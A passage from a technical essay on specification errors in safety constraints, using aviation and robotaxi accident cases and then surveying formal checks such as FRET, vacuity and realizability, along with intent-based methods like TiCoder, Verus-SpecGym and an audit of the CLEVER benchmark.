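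The choice makes sense in the air. On the runway it left the pilots with forward thrust when they had commanded reverse. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have overrun the runway at a lower speed if the engines had gone to idle when the reversers closed, so a different rule would have done less harm with the same broken sensors. The case was also foreseeable, because a Learjet 60 had produced uncommanded forward thrust in an accident in 2001. Both readings are therefore correct for the Learjet. The investigators named underinflated tyres and the captain's late decision to stop as the probable cause, with the reverser design as a contributing factor. They could not determine whether the aircraft would otherwise have stopped in time.

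### Bilbao, 2001

On 7 February 2001 an Iberia A320 hit the runway at Bilbao so hard that its nose gear collapsed. One passenger was seriously injured in the evacuation, and the damage was too costly to repair. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, gives the details.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack (α), is too large. The A320's protection was meant to keep α below the stall angle and otherwise let the pilots raise the nose when they needed to. They need to do this just before touchdown to slow the descent, in a manoeuvre called the flare.

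The specified constraint switched the protection on when

α + f × (rate of change of α) > α_prot.

With the flaps fully extended, α_prot was 12 degrees, and the highest angle the protection allowed was 15 degrees. The factor f depended on how far back the pilots held their sidesticks, the small levers that control the aircraft. It was 0 below 5 degrees of stick movement, 1 above 10 degrees, and rose evenly in between. In effect, when the pilots pulled hard, the formula projected one second ahead. Airbus had added this projection so that the protection would act sooner if a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively.

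The sensors measured the angle of attack, its rate of change and the positions of both sticks. An A320's two sticks move independently, and the computer adds their positions together. Suppose the angle of attack, α, is 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second while each pilot pulls back by 6 degrees. For one pilot alone, f would be 0.2, and the formula would give 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.8, well below the threshold of 12. With both pilots pulling, the stick inputs add up to 12 degrees, f is 1, and the formula gives 9 + 4 = 13, so the protection switches on.

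Something like this happened at Bilbao. Below 200 feet the aircraft met an updraught, then a downdraught, then another updraught, and both pilots pulled back to raise the nose. The angle of attack rose at an average of 3 or 4 degrees per second but never went above 10 degrees. The protection switched on anyway and prevented the flare. It also included a function that damped slow oscillations by lowering the nose when the aircraft lost speed. A growing tailwind was reducing the airspeed, and CIAIAC thinks this may have triggered a nose-down command just before impact.

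To switch the protection off, a pilot had to push the stick forward, which nobody does a few feet above a runway while descending at 1,200 feet per minute. The pilots kept pulling back, and the protection stayed on until the aircraft hit the ground.

Airbus first issued temporary procedures for crews to use less flap and more speed in gusty conditions, and to abandon the landing if the sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. It then changed the software, removing the look-ahead and making the protection easier to switch off below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reported at the time that this was the second modification of the protection.

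The case for specification error is stronger here than at Warsaw, because the protection existed to prevent a stall and the aircraft was not close to stalling. The look-ahead used a fast-rising angle of attack as a sign of aggressive piloting, but a gust of wind produced the same reading. CIAIAC considered the formula appropriate in other phases of flight, but not immediately before landing.

The investigators concluded from Airbus simulations that the aircraft behaved as designed. Engineers worked out the winds from the differences between a first simulation and the recorded flight, then fed those winds into a second simulation, which reproduced the aircraft's behaviour exactly. This match is limited evidence because the winds had been chosen to explain the differences. Better evidence is that simulations with earlier software, which lacked the look-ahead, did not reproduce the accident.

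This was a sensor failure only if the predicted angle counts as a measurement. The wrong prediction came from a formula that engineers had written, and they corrected the problem by changing the formula and leaving the sensors as they were.

The other candidate is the crew. Two pilots should not fly with both sticks at once, and CIAIAC recommended that Iberia train its crews to avoid it. But the A320 had a spoken "dual input" warning, so its designers knew that pilots sometimes did this, which weakens the defence that the rule assumed one pilot at the controls. The investigators concluded that the design had not considered this combination of gusts and stick movements. But the same protection had already activated wrongly in September 1999, on an A320 landing in gusts at St John in Canada, and had prevented a gentle flare there too.

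### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The main public accounts of what the software did are a recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in November 2023, and a technical study that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published in January 2024. The two accounts agree on the essentials, but neither is as independent as the Polish and Spanish investigations.

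After a collision, a driverless car should move out of traffic if it can do so without hurting anyone, and otherwise stay where it is. Stopping in the road can also cause problems, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about stationary robotaxis obstructing its crews. Cruise's specified constraint required the car to remain stationary after some types of collision and to pull over after others, including a minor impact from the side.

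The system detected the woman before the impact but did not keep track of her afterwards, although Exponent found that her legs were in view of a side camera. It classified the collision as a side impact, for which the protective response was to pull over, and the car did so at about 7 miles per hour. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, and said that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the same situation.

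Unlike the spoilers at Warsaw, the pull-over was an action that the protection itself initiated. In this situation the rule was therefore both too permissive, because it allowed the car to move with a person underneath, and too strict, because it prevented the car from staying still.

Whether the car obeyed its rule depends on how φ is written. If φ is "pull over after a side impact", the car broke the rule, because this was not a side impact, and the fault was in perception. If φ is "pull over when the software reports a side impact", the car obeyed the rule and the rule was wrong. The second version fits Jackson and Zave's framework better, because S can only refer to what the machine reads. The accuracy of the report is then an assumption in D, and that assumption was false.

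Perception failure best explains what went wrong first, because Cruise already had the right response available. According to its recall report, the desired response to such a collision is to stay still, so classifying the collision correctly would have been enough to prevent the dragging.

The case for specification error rests on how the car handled uncertain information. It had detected a pedestrian directly ahead, hit something, and lost track of her. Once it no longer detected her, the rule let it act as if no one were there. A stricter rule, which kept the car still until the system had accounted for everyone it had just seen, would have protected her with the same cameras and classifier. So both readings hold, as they do for the Learjet. In each case a signal was wrong or missing, and the rule then produced the more dangerous action.

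### When nobody has settled the intention

All of these judgments assume that there was an intended constraint for φ to differ from. A sceptic could object that people often form an intention only when a hard case forces them to, and that "what they meant" is an account they construct afterwards.

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for code to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A typical language model keeps one copy of each number, but the user may have wanted all copies of any repeated number removed. Lahiri assumes that the user has one of these in mind, and that a human developer would find out which through conversation and knowledge of the subject.

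But a user may type those words without having thought about which result she wants. If the list holds people to invite to a meeting, she will want one copy of each name. If it holds ticket numbers and a repeated number is a sign of forgery, she will want every copy of a repeated number removed. Until she considers what the list is for, there may be no fact about which reading she meant. Even the first reading leaves open which copy to keep. Keeping the first of the 2s gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and keeping the last gives 1, 3, 2, 4.

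The sceptic is right that I can have gaps, but that doesn't make it empty. People have decided to allow some possible traces, decided to forbid others, and left the rest undecided. A specification is definitely wrong if it blocks a trace from the first group or allows one from the second. An answer to "remove duplicates" that contains 2 twice is wrong on either reading, and so is one that leaves out the 1. An undecided trace does not yet give rise to a specification error, whether φ allows or blocks it.

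Hindsight can make an undecided case look as if it had been settled all along. One safeguard is to check whether the purpose people stated beforehand already covered the case. The stated purpose covered Bilbao, because a protection against stalling should not prevent a flare at 10 degrees when the limit was 15. It also covered San Francisco, because nobody at Cruise would have hesitated to say that a car should not drive off with a person underneath.

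Warsaw is less clear. Everyone wanted the reversers to work on the ground and stay shut in the air. But in 1992 experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether they should open on an aircraft at 170 knots, with one leg down, the other barely touching and the wings still carrying much of the weight. Even after the accident, the commission asked Airbus only to analyse the possibility of an override. The software still had to handle such a landing, whether or not anyone had thought about it. The designers had to choose a load for the switches, and their choice of 6,300 kilograms determined what would happen.

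## Checks that need only the written specification

An engineer can find some faults by reading the rules alone. If one rule requires a valve to be open and another requires it to be closed at the same time, she can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the valve does. Judging the 6,300-kilogram threshold at Warsaw, by contrast, required knowing what the spoilers and reversers were for.

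Software tools can search for such faults without anyone explaining the rule's purpose. They need the rule in a formal language and, for some checks, a model of the system or a log of what it did.

### Translating requirements into formal language

Most requirements start as prose, so somebody has to translate them before a tool can check them. Translation alone can expose many errors. Lutz and Ampo (1994), in *Experience Report*, describe a trial on Cassini, a NASA probe to Saturn then in development. They translated about 85 pages of requirements for its fault-protection software, which detects faults in flight and responds to them on its own. The pages covered the commands that put the spacecraft into a safe state and the program that manages the responses.

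Lutz and Ampo drew 15 pages of diagrams of the objects, states and data flows in the requirements. From these they wrote 25 pages of formal specification for PVS, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. They then listed 37 claims that should follow from the specification, for example that a fault response never changes an instrument's status during a critical sequence of commands. They proved 21 of the claims, disproved three and left 13 unproven, mostly because those were obvious or out of scope.

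Along the way they found 37 issues in the requirements. (The two totals match by coincidence.)

| Kind of issue | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented assumption | 11 | Whenever the spacecraft is in a critical attitude (orientation), the software is running a critical sequence of commands |
| Unusual or boundary case left out | 10 | Several monitors with the same priority detect faults in the same cycle |
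| Inconsistency, or a missing link between levels of requirements | 9 | High-level requirements treat later faults as symptoms of the first, while lower-level ones let a more urgent response replace the current one |
| Imprecise terminology | 6 | Two terms for the same thing |
| Logical error | 1 | A request overtaken by a more urgent one might never receive service |

The undocumented assumptions are domain assumptions, the D in Jackson and Zave's formula. Lutz and Ampo write that these assumptions were correct "in almost every case". Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, in a later account of the same work, *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, report that all 11 were correct. Some still needed documenting because a later change to the spacecraft could make them false, just as the new inlet pipe made an assumption about the water tank false.

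Proof played a small part in these discoveries. According to Easterbrook and colleagues, the undocumented assumptions emerged during translation. The logical error was first noticed in a close reading of the text, and a disproved claim later confirmed it. The translators were outsiders who did not share the requirements writers' assumptions, so they questioned everything, and spacecraft engineers had to tell them which boundary cases could really happen. Two careful people with experts to consult found the 37 issues in about 12 person-months, and a tool working alone would have found fewer. Easterbrook and colleagues do not claim that the requirements were complete or correct afterwards.

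Translation can introduce errors too. In a related study of the International Space Station, researchers gave four people the same long requirement and asked each to turn it into a table of conditions. The four tables all differed in meaning, partly because it was unclear what "in two consecutive processing frames" referred to. At most one table can match what the requirement's author meant, but all four could be free of contradictions.

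NASA's current tool for this work is FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer writes each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted English with a fixed order of fields: when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it governs, the word "shall", an optional probability, the timing and the response. The refund rule could read `RefundTool shall always satisfy amount <= 500`. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes FRET's simulator and its explanations in words and diagrams, which let the engineer check whether the formula behaves as she expects. Another NASA tool, Ogma, can generate monitors for a running robot from FRET's output, so a mistake in the FRETISH sentence ends up in the monitor.

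In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress, and ended with 117 distinct formal ones. Over ten weeks, they spent about ten hours with an expert on the robot settling what unclear phrases meant. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. For detecting collisions, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9, a figure the expert based on laboratory experience. If users of the robot would expect 0.99, no one could tell that from the formula.

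### Consistency

A set of rules is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies all of them, which means φ is not empty. A solver checks this by searching for such a behaviour. If none exists, the rules contradict each other. The refund rule is consistent because a day with a single refund of $200 satisfies it.

Engineers can also check whether a set of rules assigns exactly one response to every situation. Easterbrook and colleagues did this for combinations of failures on the Space Station's main communications bus. Their check for combinations with more than one response revealed a missing requirement. Before switching to the backup bus, the software should have tested a flag that can forbid the switch.

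### Realizability

Consistency is easy to achieve, since the agent only needs to be able to obey all the rules on one possible day. Suppose the refund company adds a second rule requiring the agent to pay every approved refund in full and in a single call. The two rules are consistent because the agent can obey both on a day when the manager approves $200, but it has to break one of them when the manager approves $600.

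A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, within the stated assumptions. Written side by side, the two definitions differ in what they require of the environment:

- **Consistent:** for some behaviour of the environment, some behaviour of the system satisfies φ.
- **Realizable:** there is one controller that satisfies φ for every allowed behaviour of the environment, choosing each action from what has happened so far.

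A tool checks realizability by solving a game between system and environment, like the one for the water tank. The original refund rule is realizable because a controller can always satisfy it by refusing every call above $500. The pair of rules is unrealizable, but it becomes realizable if the engineer adds the assumption that managers never approve more than $500. The guarantee then depends on managers keeping to that limit.

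FRET includes a realizability check, which Chakraborty and colleagues used to look for conflicts and gaps in the dressing robot's requirements. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, conclude from four of their own case studies that FRET is suited to eliciting and understanding requirements. Their conclusion is a judgment by experienced users, not a measurement of how many specification errors FRET finds or misses.

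### Repairing a specification automatically

Researchers have begun to automate the repair of unrealizable specifications. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that rewrites its own rules during operation. The rules are written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the system. The restriction makes synthesis fast enough to repeat while the system runs.

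One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It has two guarantees and, among its assumptions, one that matters here:

- Guarantee 1: if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: if methane is present, the pump is off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion.
- Assumption: high water and methane never occur together.

If high water and methane do occur together, the repair works as follows.

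1. A monitor detects that the assumption has failed.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened. Here it can simply delete the false one.
3. A synthesizer checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. They are not, so it produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The learning program weakens the guarantees until that counter-strategy no longer leads to a violation, and repeats this if the synthesizer finds another.
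5. The synthesizer builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

The repaired Guarantee 1 requires the pump to run when the water is high *and there is no methane*. This is sensible, but weakening the methane rule would also have made the specification realizable. Georgescu and colleagues choose between the two repairs by assuming that pumping in methane is highly dangerous, which is a judgment about what people want that the two formulas do not contain.

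The repaired specification provably meets three conditions: it is realizable, it permits the observed event, and it still accepts everything that satisfied the old guarantees. The repair can therefore only preserve the guarantees or weaken them. If the old guarantees expressed exactly what people meant, any weakening makes them too permissive. Some weakening was unavoidable in the mine, since a pump cannot be on and off at once, but people may have preferred a different compromise from the one the procedure found.

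In simulated mines where methane and high water could occur together, an agent with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every evaluation run, while an agent whose fixed shield enforced both original guarantees wherever possible satisfied them in none. This shows that the adaptive shield works, but not that its rules are the right ones.

The distinction is clearer in their other experiment, which uses the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. When the oxygen started falling twice as fast as assumed, the procedure deleted two guarantees about reaching divers and ended its report with the word "Success". The score measured only whether the oxygen lasted. The report lists the deleted guarantees, so a person could review them, but the repair takes effect without requiring a review.

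The refund company's two rules could go through the same procedure, since they conflict when a manager approves a $600 refund. One repair lets the agent exceed $500 when it has approval. Another requires it to pay approved refunds in full only up to $500. Both produce a working enforcer, but only the first is what the company wants. Neither repair addresses two refunds of $300, because those refunds didn't make the rules unrealizable.

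### Vacuity

A rule can also be realizable yet have no effect. Vacuity checks look for rules that a system satisfies only because the situation they govern never arises. They replace part of a rule and test whether the verdict changes. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed an automatic version in the 1990s, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi then generalized it.

A system M satisfies a rule φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and φ contains a part ψ that could be replaced with anything without changing that result. *LASA* (2025), a method for generating security rules for computer chips with language models, uses this definition. When the truth of ψ can only help φ to hold, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that it is enough to test two replacements for ψ, "true" and "false". If both give the same verdict, ψ has no effect.

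In temporal logic, the refund rule is

G(refund → amount ≤ 500),

where G means "at every step" and the arrow means "if … then". Replacing "amount ≤ 500" with "true" gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives G(refund → false), which holds only if the agent never pays a refund. An agent that does pay refunds satisfies the first version and breaks the second, so the limit has an effect and the rule passes.

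Now suppose the company changes its payment software. The old software named its refund call `issue_refund`, and the new one names it `create_refund`, but nobody updates the rule:

G(issue_refund → amount ≤ 500).

The agent sends a `create_refund` call for $5,000. The rule names `issue_refund`, so the enforcer finds no match and lets the call through. It no longer limits refunds at all. At the end of the month, its report shows 40,000 calls checked and no violations. The report is accurate and the enforcement guarantee holds, because every trace without an `issue_refund` call is in φ.

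A vacuity check on the month's log finds the fault. If "false" replaces the limit, the rule only requires that no call be named `issue_refund`, and the log still satisfies it. The check has to use the real log, because it would miss the fault on an old model of the system in which refunds still carry the old name. A correct rule is also vacuous in any month without refunds, so a vacuous result doesn't prove a fault, but it is often a good reason to investigate. Beer and colleagues reported that in new hardware designs, vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

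Easterbrook and colleagues found a condition of this kind on the Space Station. Some rules for recovering from communication errors checked whether the software had already tried a certain action "in the previous processing frame" (a frame is one cycle of its work). But after each action, the software waited for it to take effect and intervened again only after errors in two consecutive frames. By then the action was never in the previous frame, so the condition could never be true. They found this by model checking, in which a program systematically explores the states a model can reach.

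Current tools include similar checks. Certora's verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) can add `assert false`, a claim that is always false, to the end of each rule. If the verifier proves that claim, no input ever reaches the end of the rule, and proving any other claim there is no evidence that the contract is correct. Users have to turn this check on, because none of the tool's sanity checks run by default, according to Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*.

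### Mutation coverage

A rule that sometimes fires may still leave most of a system unconstrained. Mutation coverage measures this by making small changes to the system or the rule and seeing whether any check then fails. An element is covered if some change to it would make a check fail.

Running the checks again after every change is slow. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gets similar information from a single proof. The tool it describes works on Dafny, a programming language in which code carries its own specification and a verifier compares the two. When the verifier completes a proof, its solver can list the facts it used. Any element missing from the list is uncovered, and its kind indicates the fault.

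Uncovered code is either unreachable or unconstrained. Tomb and Joshi give the example of a search program whose only proof goal is that it never reads outside the list. The program could return any position and the proof would still succeed. An uncovered assumption is unnecessary to the proof, such as the requirement in the same program that the list be sorted.

An uncovered goal means that the proof is vacuous. In another example, a function is specified to return a position strictly between two others, and the program calls it with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the specification is impossible to meet, and a verifier that assumes it can prove anything. Dafny proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has an element equal to 45. By default it gives no warning, but the coverage check reveals that the proof is vacuous. The check can miss other gaps, because the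 solver's list may include facts that the proof did not need. Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice, though they have not measured it.

Suppose an engineer takes two tests directly from the text of the refund rule. The first requires the enforcer to allow a call of $500, and the second requires it to block one of $501. If she raises the limit to $600, the enforcer allows $501 and the second test fails. If she changes "at most 500" to "less than 500", the enforcer blocks $500 and the first test fails. Deleting the rule also makes a test fail. The tests catch all three changes, so the rule has full coverage for them.

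Changing the agent's behaviour reveals more. The enforcer blocks a $700 refund, but no check fails if the agent splits a $600 refund into two payments of $300. Mutation coverage can therefore find the behaviour that the company wanted to prevent. It also finds many other changes that the rule doesn't constrain, such as rewording the email to the customer or paying an hour later, and the company is usually happy to allow these. Mutation coverage can't rank the split refund above the other changes, though someone who knows what the limit is for could pick it out of the list.

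### Why the refund error survives

The refund rule is consistent, realizable and not vacuous, and tests detect a change to any part of it. But it still lets a customer receive $600 without approval. Better versions of the same checks would not detect this problem, as a comparison of two companies shows.

Suppose two companies use the same agent, the same enforcer and the same rule against refunds above $500, and their logs are identical. The first wants to limit single payments, because its bank charges a fee on any transfer above $500. The second wants to limit what a customer receives in a day. The rule is right only for the first. Every check described here uses only the rule, sometimes with a model, a log or tests taken from the rule's text. These are the same for both companies, so each check must give both the same result. To tell the companies apart, an engineer needs information from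 outside the specification, such as a manager's answer to whether a customer may receive two $300 refunds in one day.

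## Checks against what people meant

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. If so, the refund company's engineer has to ask the manager, but the rule covers far more possible days than any manager could judge one by one. Researchers have therefore developed methods that instead use answers people have already given, or that need only a few new ones.

### Scoring a rule against known answers

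Lahiri describes a way to score a specification before anyone has written the program. It starts from a list of inputs, each with an output that people agree is correct. The specification should accept every one of these pairs. The scorer then alters each output to make it wrong, and the specification should reject the result. This gives two fractions:

- Acceptance = correct pairs that the specification accepts ÷ all correct pairs.
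- Rejection = altered pairs that the specification rejects ÷ all altered pairs.

A specification that is too strict lowers the acceptance fraction, and one that is too permissive lowers the rejection fraction. Neither fraction means much alone, since a rule that blocks everything scores 0 on acceptance and 1 on rejection, and a rule that allows everything scores the reverse.

For the refund rule, the input is the amount the company owes a customer that day and any approval, and the output is the amount the agent pays. Five invented inputs give ten cases.

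| Owed to the customer | Correct payment | Does the rule allow it? | Altered payment | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | Yes | $200, three times | No |
| $300 | $300 | Yes | $300, twice | No |
| $450 | $450 | Yes | $4,500 | Yes |
| $500 | $500 | Yes | $501 | Yes |
| $600, approved by telephone | $600 | No | $6,000 | Yes |

Acceptance is 4/5 (0.8) and rejection is 3/5 (0.6). The three failures occur because the rule ignores approvals and the running total, both known faults.

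The scores depend heavily on who chooses the cases. An engineer who thinks the limit applies to single payments would probably alter the amounts and never repeat a payment. If she replaces the two repeated payments with single payments of $2,000 and $3,000, and doesn't think of telephone approvals, the same rule scores 1 on both measures. Lahiri acknowledges that a handful of correct pairs may miss behaviour that the specification wrongly rejects, and that the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

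Even so, this kind of scoring has caught errors that experts missed. One was in the common-elements specification mentioned earlier, which GPT-4 had written in Dafny. For two lists, a and b, it made two demands:

- If x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b.
- No value appears in the result twice.

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], whose common elements are 2 and 3, five results meet both requirements of this specification, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong": [2, 3], [3, 2], [2], [3] and the empty list. The empty list meets both requirements for any two inputs, so a program that always returns it would pass verification.

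The fault is in the first demand, which uses "if" where it should use "if and only if". With that change, x must be in the result whenever it is in both lists, and the only results allowed are 2, 3 and 3, 2. Automated scoring found the omission, but only because some alterations removed an element from the result. The faulty specification correctly rejects results with an added element, such as 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3. In the same evaluation, the scoring also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying and pasting had made inconsistent.

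Specifications written by AI models tend to accept correct programs more reliably than they reject faulty ones. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), cited by Dai and colleagues, tested specifications that GPT-5 had written for a standard set of small Python tasks. Among those that raised no false alarm on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty variant.

### Asking where readings disagree

A manager's time is limited, so the engineer should ask about cases that some readings of the policy allow and others forbid. For instance, the $500 limit could be read as applying to each call, each calendar day or any 24-hour period. The engineer would learn less from asking about a single $200 refund, because every reading allows it.

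| Refunds without approval | Per call | Per calendar day | Per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 on Monday at 10:00 and $300 at 15:00 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| $300 on Monday at 23:00 and $300 on Tuesday at 01:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Two answers from the manager are enough to pick out one of the three readings. In principle, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ readings, so ten answers could distinguish 1,024.

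TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, applies this idea to code. A user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs and turns them into proposed tests. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

Lahiri illustrates this with a request to find the elements that two lists share. The user accepts [2, 3] as the answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The rejection shows that the result should contain no repeats. The Dafny specification for the same task rested on that assumption, but someone comparing the stock of two warehouses might have wanted both 2s.

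In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported a lower mental workload with TiCoder, and most preferred to work with it. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the group was small and worked on benchmark problems. The study measured how well people judged code, which is easier to score than how well a rule matches their intentions.

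The method can raise questions only where the candidates differ. The three readings above all apply the limit to each account separately, so comparing them would not prompt the engineer to ask whether a customer with two accounts should have a single limit across both. Lahiri also points out that generating enough plausible candidates becomes resource-intensive for large pieces of code.

### Writing the rule twice

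When nobody is available to answer questions, one option is to have a model write the specification many times and keep the most common version. This fails when the most common version is wrong, as it was in the downward-step task that Dai and colleagues use as their example. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight wrongly accepted −1 when a step existed and only five were correct, so a vote chose the faulty version.

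Their remedy is to make the model write the specification in two different formal languages, which they construct separately for each task:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and turns these into the vocabulary of two new languages. Both can express every draft, but the resulting expressions have different structures.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
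4. A solver compares them across the two languages and accepts those that it can prove equivalent to one in the other language.

One language might build the refund rule from two units, "if the call is a refund, then …" and "the amount is at most 500". The other might use three, "if … then …", "the call is a refund" and "the amount is at most 500". The model therefore cannot write one version and swap the words to get the other. It has to work out the rule again, and Dai and colleagues expect it to repeat fewer of its mistakes.

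Pairs of wrong specifications were modestly less likely to share the same error when the two were in different languages. On the easier of two sets of programming tasks, both specifications were wrong in the same way in 25.2% of pairs in a single language and 21.9% of pairs across two languages. On the harder set, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

The accepted specifications were correct more often than those chosen by a vote. Across the six combinations of model settings and task sets, 50% to 81% of them passed the tests for both kinds of error, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. The method achieved this by accepting a specification for fewer tasks, 30% of the easier ones and 9% of the harder ones, while voting did so for 73% and 49%. Voting accepted too many, because the initial drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

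In 38.9% of the 216 failures that Dai and colleagues analysed, a wrong specification was accepted. They attribute this to the drafts, because the versions in both languages come from the same drafts. In most of these cases, no draft was correct.

Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a question to ask the user. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, without saying what to do if the first word is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language gave "false" for an empty word, while all ten in the other gave "true", which was also the benchmark's answer. Neither answer is obviously right.

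Agreement between two versions of a rule is weaker evidence when both come from the same understanding of the task. The refund engineer could write her rule as "no refund exceeds $500" and then as "the largest refund of the day is at most $500". A solver would prove the two equivalent, and both would allow two refunds of $300, totaling $600. Writing a second version is a good way to catch slips such as "less than" for "at most", because the author is unlikely to make the same slip in a different notation. It is much worse for catching a misunderstanding, because she would have the same misunderstanding whichever notation she used.

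A second author should help catch specification errors. The four people who turned one Space Station requirement into tables each gave it a different meaning, so comparing any two tables would have revealed a problem. But two authors can make the same mistake if both learned the policy from the same badly worded memo. Dai and colleagues tested only language models, so their figures do not measure how often two human authors would make the same error.

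### Running specifications as tests

Test-based scoring needs many cases, especially cases that a specification should reject. Agarwal and colleagues found such cases on Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can try to break it with an input of their own, called a hack. Hacks are useful for testing specifications because people wrote them to exploit mistakes in real programs.

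Verus-SpecGym gives an AI agent a contest problem in English and has it write a specification in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One part of the specification describes valid inputs and the other describes correct outputs. The test cases therefore fall into four groups, shown here for the earlier task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list.

| Test case | What a correct specification does | Example | Average number per problem |
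|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accepts it | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 80 |
| Invalid input | Rejects it | The list 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted | 21 |
| Correct output | Accepts it | −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | 78 |
| Wrong output | Rejects it | Position 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | 55 |

A single hack can supply several of these. If Codeforces rejects the hack's input, it becomes an example of an invalid input. Otherwise it becomes an example of a valid one, and the attacked program's output becomes an example of a correct or wrong output, depending on how Codeforces judges it.

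Verus specifications are logical statements written for a verifier, and normally nobody can run them. Agarwal and colleagues first try to prove with the verifier that the specification accepts or rejects a test case. If neither can be proved, they translate the specification into an ordinary Rust function and run it on the case. The specification passes only if it gives the right answer on every test in all four groups.

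Six models attempted 581 problems, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The agents saw three sample tests, all of them cases that should be accepted.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test that calls for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
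| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The gap between the two columns matters more. Nearly one in five of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have accepted but also something they should have rejected. An engineer who tested only with correct examples would have approved these faulty specifications.

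The lowest scores partly reflect trouble with Verus. Many specifications from the last three models in the table failed because they did not compile, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Among the other failures, Agarwal and colleagues describe specifications that omitted a condition on the input, rejected correct answers, or accepted wrong ones, such as a rectangle that was not the best available.

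Two further results suggest that neither programming skill nor a second reading by the same model is an adequate safeguard against wrong specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, so it could usually solve the problems it had failed to specify correctly. When asked to judge 191 of its own wrong specifications, it approved 49.

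A specification can pass these tests and still be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the specifications with smaller sets of tests, those sets missed some of the errors, although adding tests helped less and less as the sets grew. A larger set would presumably have found a few more.

### An audit of 161 reference specifications

Another way to judge a new specification is to compare it with one an expert has already written. CLEVER, a benchmark published in 2025, does this for 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The AI system under test must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all these steps for one of the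 161 tasks.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, examined whether the references deserved this role. They ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on every task. An agent that could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference had to give one of three reasons: it had failed to find a proof, one of the specifications contradicted the description or its examples, or both were reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. The last two required supporting arguments, typically a concrete input on which the specification went wrong.

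Sosso and colleagues based their final verdicts on three rounds with the Claude agent and inspected its output themselves. They then sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them.

| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference is arguably wrong | 80 |
| The reference is reasonable, but so is another reading | 13 |
| A supporting definition is faulty | 1 |
| An agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 65 |
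| No verdict | 2 |

So people had written 161 specifications to serve as the standard of correctness, and half of them were wrong.

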